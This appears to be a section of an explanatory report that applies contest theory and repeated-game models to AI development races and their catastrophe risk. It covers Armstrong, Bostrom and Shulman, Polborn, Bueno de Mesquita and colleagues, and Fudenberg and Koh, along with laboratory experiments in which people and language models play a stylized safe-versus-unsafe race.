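Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 that goes to the first to win two rounds, and each round is a Tullock contest. If each firm has won once, each spends 25 in the final round and expects a profit of 25. In the round before, one firm is a win ahead. This leader gets 100 if it wins again and a level contest worth 25 if it loses, so its stake is 75. The laggard gets the level contest if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its stake is 25. When two firms have stakes of V₁ and V₂, the first spends V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)². The leader therefore spends 14.1 and the laggard 4.7.

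| State of the race | Effort per firm | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 16.4 each | 32.8 |
| One firm a win ahead | 14.1 by the leader, 4.7 by the laggard | 18.8 |
| One win each | 25 each | 50 |

Total effort falls by more than 40% once a firm gets ahead. If the trailing firm catches up, which happens a quarter of the time, total effort jumps to its highest level.

A built-in advantage has a similar effect in a single round. Corchón considers two firms with the same costs, one of which would win with probability q if both made the same effort. In equilibrium, each firm spends q(1 − q)V. If the prize V is 100, each spends 25 when the odds are even, 16 when they are 80 to 20, and 9 when they are 90 to 10.

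A weak firm may stay out of the race. Under Corchón's condition, a third firm facing two equal leaders stays out if its effort costs at least twice as much as theirs. For a fourth firm facing three equal leaders, the threshold is one and a half times as much. The remaining firms then compete as though the weak firm did not exist.

Oligopoly theory predicts that tacit coordination is easier to sustain when firms are evenly matched, since restraint lasts only if the smallest firm also finds it worthwhile. Contest theory predicts that evenly matched firms race hardest. The two predictions are compatible because the second applies only when firms fail to restrain themselves. A rival catching up with the leader therefore makes tacit coordination easier to sustain if the firms manage it at all, but makes the race fiercer if they don't.

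### A model of the race to general AI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, apply contest theory directly to AI. Teams compete to build the first artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle any kind of problem as well as a human. Unlike in a raffle, it is possible that nobody wins. Team i's chance of success is

aᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + X),

where xᵢ is its investment and X is the total investment of all teams. The number aᵢ is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows, and bᵢ is the difficulty of the research. A larger bᵢ lowers the team's chance in the same way as extra investment by a rival.

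Each team also has the unusual goal of maximizing its chance of winning rather than its profit, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. If the prize is V and a unit of investment costs 1, a team is willing to invest until total investment reaches aᵢV − bᵢ, where it breaks even.

Suppose two teams, A and B, compete for a prize of 100, and the difficulty is 20 for both. A's maximum chance of success is 0.8 and B's is 0.7. A will invest until their combined investment reaches 60, while B will stop at 50. So A invests 60 and B stays out, which gives A a 60% chance of winning, just enough to cover its costs. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part, and that the difficulty of the task will keep their number small. In 2018 they estimated that there were at most about six serious contenders.

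In this model, total investment is the same however many equally strong teams there are, and any division of it between them is an equilibrium. One team with A's abilities would invest 60, and four such teams would invest 60 between them. This follows from the assumption that teams spend everything they expect to win.

That assumption is strong. If A were alone and wanted profit, it would invest only 20. Naudé and Dimitri also consider the case where the stronger team maximizes profit while the weaker one still wants only to win. In the example, A then invests 8.75 and B invests 41.25, which gives B a 41% chance of success and A only 10%, even though A has the better technology. Total investment falls only from 60 to 50, so one firm that cares about winning above all can offset most of another's cut by investing more itself.

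The model also implies that only one of the strongest teams should be racing, unless they are exactly equal or have different goals. But several firms have competed at the frontier for years.

Naudé and Dimitri use the model to compare policies. A tax on the winner makes every team willing to invest less. A 25% tax would cut A's investment from 60 to 40, and a 75% tax would stop it. They suggest taxing the winner at a higher rate the more dangerous its system is, which would require the government to measure the danger.

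A second prize for partial success makes a firm invest more. If A had up to a 20% chance of a lesser result worth half the main prize, it would invest 70 instead of 60, because the same research raises its chance of both. A consolation payment that every loser received regardless of effort would instead weaken the incentive to race, because it would narrow the gap between winning and losing.

### How people behave in contests

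Participants in laboratory contests usually spend more than theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments on Tullock contests between equal players. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%, and the excess ranged from 10% to 256% across those 28 experiments. In several, the average participant lost money. In the two exceptions, participants were given little to spend relative to the prize.

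Budgets affect effort even when they are large enough to cover the equilibrium effort. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium effort is 22.5. Participants with 60 to spend averaged 29.3, while those with 40 averaged 21.0. Mistakes could explain this pattern, since a confused participant who picks a number at random from 0 to 60 will spend 30 on average. Sheremeta cautions that people may also spend more freely when they have more.

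Some participants seem to value winning for its own sake. At the end of another experiment, Sheremeta offered groups of four a prize worth nothing and told them they would still have to pay for their effort. More than 40% spent something anyway, and those who spent more on the worthless prize had also tended to spend more on the real ones. If the heads of AI firms similarly value being first, winning is worth more to them than the profits at stake.

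Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, tested the effect of group size directly. Participants in groups of two, four or nine each had 1,200 tokens and competed for a prize of 1,000. They played ten rounds, against different rivals each time, so they had little opportunity to develop mutual restraint. The actual figures below are approximate.

| Tokens | Two players | Four players | Nine players |
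|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium effort per player | 250 | 188 | 99 |
| Actual effort per player | 325 | 302 | 326 |
| Actual total effort | 650 | 1,208 | 2,935 |

Average effort per player did not differ significantly between group sizes, so four players together spent more than the prize was worth, and nine spent almost three times its value. Participants in larger groups also learned less from experience. When players in pairs changed their effort, they moved toward the more profitable choice 65% of the time, compared with 49% in groups of nine.

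These results fit the broad claim that a large prize makes each competitor push hard no matter how many there are, but they contradict the exact formula. They also suggest that a smaller group does less damage overall, because the total grows almost in proportion to the number of players.

Rivals might hold back if they kept meeting each other. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021) tested this in *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, where 180 students competed for a prize of 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds. Some kept the same rivals, while others got new ones at random each round. Pairs that stayed together spent an average of 53.9 tokens per player, compared with 58.9 for changing pairs. In groups of three, keeping the same rivals made no significant difference (59.6 against 56.5).

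Baik and colleagues think pairs did better because a player could answer a high bid with another high bid and hurt only the player who had provoked it. In a group of three, the same response also hurts someone who did nothing wrong. But even the pairs that stayed together only reduced their overspending, and still spent about 20% more than the one-shot equilibrium effort of 45. They knew how many rounds there would be, which may have discouraged them from trying to spend less than the equilibrium.

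Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, studied how players react to being ahead or behind, which experiments with a single round per prize cannot show. In their experiments, research moved a firm up a technological ladder one step at a time, and they made competition fiercer by cutting the profits of firms that were level. Level firms then invested more in research, while firms that had fallen behind invested less, especially when the game was likely to be short. This supports the prediction that a race is most intense between equals and that falling behind discourages effort.

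A board of directors might make fewer careless mistakes than a student, but it has far more money to spend and may have staked its reputation on winning. It is therefore hard to say whether real firms would overspend more or less than students do.

### When the same contest recurs

A model can combine contest theory with repeated-game theory by having the firms compete for a new prize each round. For example, a firm might win this year's largest customers and have to compete again for next year's. The firms could then tacitly agree to make almost no effort, leave each prize to chance, and race in every later round if any firm breaks the agreement.

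Friedman's condition from the previous section still applies, so the discount factor, δ, must be at least (D − R)/(D − P). When all n firms make no effort, each has an equal chance of the prize, so the profit from restraint, R, is V/n. A firm that races alone can make a tiny effort and win for certain, so its profit, D, is practically V. After that, the firms return to the ordinary contest, where the profit, P, is V/n². Therefore

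δ ≥ (V − V/n)/(V − V/n²) = (1 − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n²) = n/(n + 1).

The threshold is 0.67 for two firms, 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four. As in oligopoly, restraint is easier when there are fewer firms. But each threshold is higher than under simple price competition, because retaliation is milder. A price war leaves no firm with any profit, whereas firms in a Tullock contest still expect some.

The size of the prize cancels out of the formula only if future prizes grow in the same proportion as the current one. Larger prizes then make cheating more tempting, but the future prizes also become more valuable in the same proportion.

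Firms need less patience to sustain a smaller cut in effort. *Collusion in Large Contests* (Brookins and Jindapon, 2024) shows that firms with any discount factor above zero can sustain some reduction. Two firms competing for a prize of 100 could each hold their effort at 10 instead of 25 with a discount factor of 0.31. Four firms making the same proportional cut, from 18.75 to 7.5, would need a discount factor of 0.47.

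The thresholds also fall if a tiny effort is not enough to win. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise* (Boudreau and Shunda 2015) analyzes a contest in which luck always plays some part, as though each firm began with some free effort. If that free effort is 5 and the prize is 100, full restraint requires a discount factor of about 0.43 for two firms, 0.52 for three and 0.56 for four. The size of the prize now matters, because a larger prize gives firms reason to spend more, and luck then counts for less. If the prize is 1,000 instead, the threshold for two firms rises to 0.60. AI development probably involves at least this much luck, since a lab that sped up while its rivals paused could still fail to make the breakthrough it wanted.

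Inequality makes restraint harder in the standard contest, even though it makes racing less intense. In Corchón's example with unequal odds, a firm that would win with probability q at equal effort needs a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + q) to hold back. Two evenly matched firms both need 0.67. When the odds are 80 to 20, the weaker firm needs 0.83, because it gets so little from leaving the prize to chance. If restraint fails, the unequal firms spend 16 each, while evenly matched firms spend 25 each. The result may depend on the kind of inequality, since Boudreau and Shunda cite a model by Amegashie in which restraint becomes easier when the firms value the prize differently.

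Brookins and Jindapon are testing the theory on groups of four. Participants compete for a prize of 120, and the discount factor is either 0.8, which just meets the threshold for full restraint, or 0.5. In their early results, participants spent about 11 units less with the higher discount factor, which represents greater patience. Even so, fitted average spending started near 39 and fell only to about 24 after some 45 rounds. That is slightly above the one-shot equilibrium of 22.5, so on average the groups did not restrain themselves.

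The n/(n + 1) condition does not apply to a prize that firms can win only once. If all firms hold back, each expects V/n, while a firm that races alone gets V. There is no later prize in either case, so patience cannot sustain restraint. In intermediate cases, the winner of any round might end the rivalry for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, two firms can sustain full restraint only if the chance of another contest after each round is at least 74%, and four firms only if it is at least 89%.

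A single prize leaves some room for restraint if winning it takes many steps. Boudreau and Shunda describe models from the early 1990s, by Yang and by Leininger and Yang, in which two players take turns deciding whether to add to their spending. If the race has no fixed end, each can hold back for as long as the other does and match any increase. Spending can then stay low, possibly at the minimum. The threat of matching works because the response comes before anyone has won, so each player must see the other's latest step in time to match it.

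## Adding the risk of a shared disaster: models with a one-time choice between speed and safety

In an ordinary contest, a firm that pushes too hard wastes its own money. If speed can also cause a disaster that ruins every firm, each firm has a selfish reason to slow down, but the reason is weaker than it should be. Suppose three rivals are each worth 300, and if one of them speeds up, the chance of a disaster that wipes out all three rises by one percentage point. The added risk costs the three firms 9 in total on average, but the firm that speeds up bears only 3 of that, so it will speed up if doing so brings it 5 in extra profit. Its rivals bear the other 6, which economists call an externality.

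The simplest models of this problem let each firm choose once between speed and safety, without seeing what the others have chosen.

### Winning by cutting precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the best-known model of this kind. In it, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, because the other teams never finish.

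The maximum ability, μ, measures how much ability counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.5, a team with no ability can beat the most capable team by dropping all its precautions while that team keeps all of its own. If μ is 5, dropping all precautions makes up for only a fifth of the range in ability.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

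Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

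s = μ/(en),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. Neither team has improved its odds of winning, and each expects a payoff of 0.25, when both could have had 0.50 by choosing complete safety. But if one team is completely safe, the other does best to lower its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 67% and its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. The teams are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though a disaster would hurt both of them.

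### Enmity, numbers and knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know more. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams take more precautions because they are likely to win anyway, while weaker teams accept more risk for a chance of winning.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to choose a safety level low enough that the runner-up won't undercut it. Let Δ be its lead in capability. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would need a safety level just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up is indifferent when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. The winning AI is therefore more dangerous when the two teams are closer in capability.

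The table applies these formulas to a race in which μ is 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Three teams | Four teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, teams know no capabilities | 0% | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| Enmity 1, teams know their own | 33% | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, teams know everyone's | 42% | 53% | 61% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, teams know no capabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
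| Enmity 0.5, teams know their own | 19% | 25% | 36% | 44% |
| Enmity 0.5, teams know everyone's | 23% | 32% | 39% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk of disaster, because a team that minds losing less will risk less to win. Adding teams usually increases the risk. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a given cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely when there are more teams.

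The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' ability, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. No team in the model learns how careful its rivals have been, so the result doesn't show that monitoring rivals' conduct would be dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues note exceptions to both patterns. When μ and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own, though it is lowest, at 50%, when they know no one's, including their own. And when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, more teams make the race safer, because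 only weak teams take risks and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

The percentages follow from convenient assumptions, such as every capability being equally likely, so they are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues instead base their advice on whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. They favor merging teams, building trust and sharing technology between teams, and steering research toward approaches where taking fewer safety precautions gives little advantage.

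### When the least careful firm endangers everyone

The advice to merge depends on the assumption that losing teams never build anything. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops that assumption and reaches a different conclusion about the number of teams. Each player in the model develops its own version of a risky technology and decides how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which raises the player's chance of winning a Tullock contest. But the chance of a disaster depends on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, and a disaster harms everyone.

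A player with tighter restrictions than some rival gives up strength without making anyone safer. Polborn shows that in any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all end up equally reckless, even if they value the prize differently. The player who values the prize most determines how reckless the group can be.

Players may run a very large risk of disaster even when they fear it much more than they want to win. Suppose a disaster is ten times as bad for each player as winning is good, and the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. Under Polborn's formula, if each player's strength is raised to the power of 3 in the contest, the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium is 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 5.2% with four. If the power is 30, which makes a small lead matter far more, the chances are 42%, 39% and 35%.

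In Polborn's model, the risk of disaster is higher with two developers than with one or with three or more, provided the prize is worth no more to a player than avoiding the disaster. A player's own loss from a disaster hardly shrinks when others join, since "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die", but in a larger field, slightly relaxing safety is less likely to decide who wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, so each team has less to lose from carelessness as the field grows. Several AI firms already have powerful models in use at the same time, which fits Polborn's assumption better. If the danger comes only from the first system to pass some threshold, the model of Armstrong and colleagues fits better.

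Polborn's game also has an equilibrium in which every player drops all restrictions. If one rival has done so, the others can't reduce the risk by being careful and would only make themselves weaker. The choice between this outcome and the safest equilibrium resembles a stag hunt, so players who trusted one another could avoid the worst outcome. Polborn notes that if the players chose in turn instead of simultaneously, only the safest equilibrium would remain. Even that equilibrium can be dangerous, as the 42% figure shows.

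### Racing toward a prize worth less than nothing

Neither of these models requires firms to spend resources on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

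In a simplified version, a firm's chance of being first equals its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe equals the fraction of its own budget that it spends on safety. A safe win is worth 100, and losing or causing a disaster is worth nothing. Each of n equal firms then spends (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed, which is 33% for two firms, 40% for three and 43% for four. The chance of disaster is the same percentage. Firms spend more on speed when there are more of them because each accounts for a smaller share of the total, so extra spending raises its chance of winning proportionally more. Spending 1% more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5% when there are two firms and about 0.75% when there are four.

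This is the opposite of the result in an earlier paper that Polborn also coauthored. In that paper's model, the number of players didn't affect anyone's resources, and loosening restrictions didn't use up resources. In the baseline version of Gan's model, too, each lab races harder when there are more labs. Theory therefore gives no general answer to whether having fewer firms makes the race safer.

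Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. With more firms than that, competition makes AGI so dangerous that a firm should expect to lose by reaching it, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out of the race.

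For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 200 in a disaster, and competition has pushed the chance of disaster up to 40%. The firm that builds AGI first can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, while each of the others can expect −80. A firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody will, it would much rather build it itself. With four equal firms, each expects −65 from racing. A firm that drops out expects −80 if the other three keep racing and the risk stays the same. It would gain from leaving only if its exit cut the chance of disaster from 40% to below 32.5%.

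According to UChicago Harris, this could explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This explanation fits the firms' behavior but is hard to confirm, because a firm might also support regulation to keep out newcomers.

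A firm may do better by staying in the race but committing to go more slowly. In the simplified version above, two firms each spend 33% of their budgets on speed and expect a payoff of 33.3. If one commits to 28%, its rival does best by cutting its own share to about 32%, because it now needs less speed to have the same chance of winning. The chance of disaster falls from 33% to 30%. The committed firm's payoff rises slightly, to 33.7, and its rival's rises to 36.3.

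The commitment has to be credible because, once its rival had slowed, the firm that made it would do better to go back up to 33%. A rival that foresaw this would not slow down in the first place. The example also shows why a firm might wait for another to commit first, since most of the benefit goes to the firm that didn't commit.

Governments could also try to slow the race by restricting resources such as computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average, but the effect on AGI's danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because the firms can devote more to safety alongside their capability work.

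This is plausibly because extra speed saves less time when a firm is already fast. If the expected wait is ten years divided by a firm's speed, raising the speed from 1 to 2 saves five years, but raising it from 4 to 5 saves only six months. A firm that expects to benefit from AGI wants it soon, and a larger budget lets the firm get it fairly soon while still putting more into safety. Above the critical number, each firm would prefer AGI to come later. When all the firms have more resources, a firm's own caution delays AGI less, so the firm has less reason to hold back.

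Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and capability. The researchers also see a case for a publicly funded AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed, which would encourage private firms to be more careful. Both ideas assume that governments could judge whether the number of firms was below the critical level. Nobody has measured that level, and it would depend on how likely and how harmful a disaster was.

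### People and language models in a simplified race

In 2026, researchers put first people and then language models into a stylized AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited about 340 people online and paired them up. Each played a company that chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward by 1.0 step and an Unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round, 2.4 against 1.0 if the rival chose Safe and 2.0 against 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it averaged nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied companies split it.

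Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of losing everything, but only for players who won or tied. The probability was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Unlike in the models above, a player's unsafe choices created this risk only for that player.

Small leads were very valuable in this game. Two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 from a nine-round race: 9 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize. If one of them switched to Unsafe for a single round, it would win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice would add only a 10% chance of losing everything, and the player's expected payoff would rise to about 99.

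People chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether a higher maximum risk made people more careful, and found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%. A separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either, but the rival's behavior did. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of a person choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

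People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead, though this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for their first move. In the innovation experiments of Aghion and his coauthors, by contrast, falling behind made players invest less. The difference may arise because a setback in the AI race could hit only a player who won or tied, so a player who was losing had little to lose by taking risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their planned tests detected no effects, so they need confirmation.

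In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same two-player game to seven language models and compared them with the people from the earlier experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

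The remaining model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Most models also varied much less in their play than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' histories into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the people, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on what its rival had just done.

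The models were also easy to steer. Telling a model that it played for a highly risk-tolerant executive instead of a highly cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the group grew, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret. No people took part in these larger races.

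It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not test the seven models in the comparison this way. The language-model races therefore offer little evidence about how AI firms would behave. The human results are more informative because they suggest that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves.

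### No chance to respond

The models of Armstrong and colleagues, Polborn, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not allow such responses. Fudenberg and Koh describe the Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita models as static games, in which firms decide only once. Rivals in a static game can't later punish a firm for cutting safety or reward its restraint with their own. Even the committed firm in the example above, which moves first, can't make its caution depend on what its rival then does. These models therefore exclude tacit coordination by construction, so racing in them is no evidence that real firms, which can observe and respond to each other, would fail to coordinate.

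This omission can matter a lot. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, each team gets 0.50 if both are completely safe, 0.54 if it alone cuts its safety, and 0.25 in the one-time equilibrium. If the same two teams ran that race repeatedly, Friedman's condition would give a critical discount factor of only about 0.15, compared with 0.50 for two firms competing on price. Complete safety would be easy to sustain, because a team that cheated would gain only 0.04 once and then lose 0.25 in every later race.

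But the first AGI can be built only once, so a firm's response could deter a rival only if it came during the race.

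## When two self-interested firms slow down without an agreement

During a race, a rival's response can deter a firm only if the two can see each other's progress and change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can do both. The firms care only about profit, have no agreement and face no regulator, yet under some conditions they slow AI development to a safe pace.

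### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the total progress it has made. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. The level safety has reached is the safety threshold, and there is no danger while both firms are at or below it. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how far that firm is above the threshold, so if the firm pauses there, the hazard lasts until safety catches up.

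In this model, pacing means moving at speed g, in step with safety. A firm can resume development after a pause, whereas in *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is final.

Development has no direct cost. A firm with capability A earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where B is its rival's capability. Here α measures how much a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's capability lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they progress equally.

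The examples below use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. With these values, an extra 0.1 of capability raises a firm's own profit by 22% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Over one time unit, each firm's profit grows 2.7-fold if both race and 1.6-fold if both pace. The time unit is arbitrary and could be a month or several years.

### Why the leader waits and the follower catches up

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, what it does depends on its position:

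- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may first race to a chosen distance above the safety threshold. It then waits for safety or its rival to catch up.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then pace along it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety arrives, and if they are far above it, they race.

The follower races because catching up raises its profit and does not increase the hazard, which depends only on the leader. The leader can remove the hazard by slowing down, but it then loses its lead. Slowing down is worthwhile for the leader only if the follower also slows down once it catches up.

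In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1 and discounts future profits at a rate r of 3 per time unit. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to it, where 1 is a full time unit of profit at the starting rate. If the leader paces and the follower keeps racing after catching up, the leader gets 0.340. If the follower instead starts pacing once the firms are level, the paper's formulas give the leader 0.370.

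A leader with a large advantage won't wait. In the same example with a constant hazard of 0.9, it keeps racing if its lead is more than about 0.29. At that threshold, it earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival. Tacit restraint in this model is therefore easier between close rivals, as in oligopoly theory.

Firms also stop waiting if safety is too far behind, because they would lose growth during a long pause while the hazard continued. With a constant hazard of 0.7, level firms will pause for at most 0.07 time units, and with a hazard of 0.9, for at most 0.12. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they race even under the pacing strategy. So if frontier AI is already well ahead of safety, firms following this strategy would not slow down.

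### Three ranges of risk

Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of safety avoids the hazard but gives up 1 − g of capability per time unit. Its profit grows more slowly, by (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival also slows down and by (1 − g)α if its rival keeps racing. These two reductions, 0.5 and 1.0 in the example, are the cutoffs between three ranges of the hazard.

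The table gives the value of a firm's future profits when r is 3. The third column is for a leader so far ahead that its rival never catches up.

| Hazard | Both race | Leader paces, rival races | Both pace | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
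| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

Below 0.5, both firms would rather race together than pace together. No threat can make them pace forever, because a firm that races from a level start gets at least the value in the "both race" column whatever its rival does. The firms might still slow down temporarily. Fudenberg and Koh rule that out only for firms that discount the future heavily, which in this example means r plus the hazard exceeds 5.

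Between 0.5 and 1.0, both firms prefer pacing, but either strategy is an equilibrium if both follow it. A firm that expects its rival to race forever does best to race too.

Above 1.0, the hazard is so high that a firm with a lead would rather pace for a while even if its rival never slows down. It is therefore no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race in every situation. This result depends on one firm being ahead, because if the firms are level and one races, the other cannot lower the hazard by slowing down, no matter how high the hazard is.

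### Faster safety and more patient firms

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by keeping pace with it. With a hazard of 0.7, racing is the only equilibrium when g is 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria when g is 0.5, and pacing is the only equilibrium when g is 0.75.

The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as the leader gets further ahead of safety. Faster safety progress then also makes racing less dangerous, because it narrows that gap. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

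Patience doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. When the hazard rises with distance, patience favors pacing because the worst danger comes late in the race and a patient firm gives it more weight. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firm as it is under the rising hazard. In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.90 when r is 3. With the same rising hazard, it would be about 1.12 for a more patient firm with an r of 2, which is in the range where only pacing is an equilibrium. For a very impatient firm with an r of 8, it would be about 0.41, where only racing is an equilibrium.

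### The threat of a future race

Firms can also sustain pacing with a trigger strategy, in which each firm paces until its rival speeds up and then races. If the rival notices immediately, a firm that speeds up gains nothing before the rival responds. The strategy therefore works whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, which in the example requires a hazard of at least 0.5. The threat to race is credible up to a hazard of 1.0, because up to that point racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

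The firms can cooperate in a way that raises both their profits and the risk of disaster. If they are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns developing above the safety threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. In the example, this requires r plus the hazard to be less than 2.

The threat is weaker when a firm is slow to notice that its rival has started racing. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability stays private for a lag L before it is deployed and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps this lead in the race that follows.

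| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 time units |
| 0.7 | 0.20 time units |
| 0.8 | 0.35 time units |
| 0.9 | 0.61 time units |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

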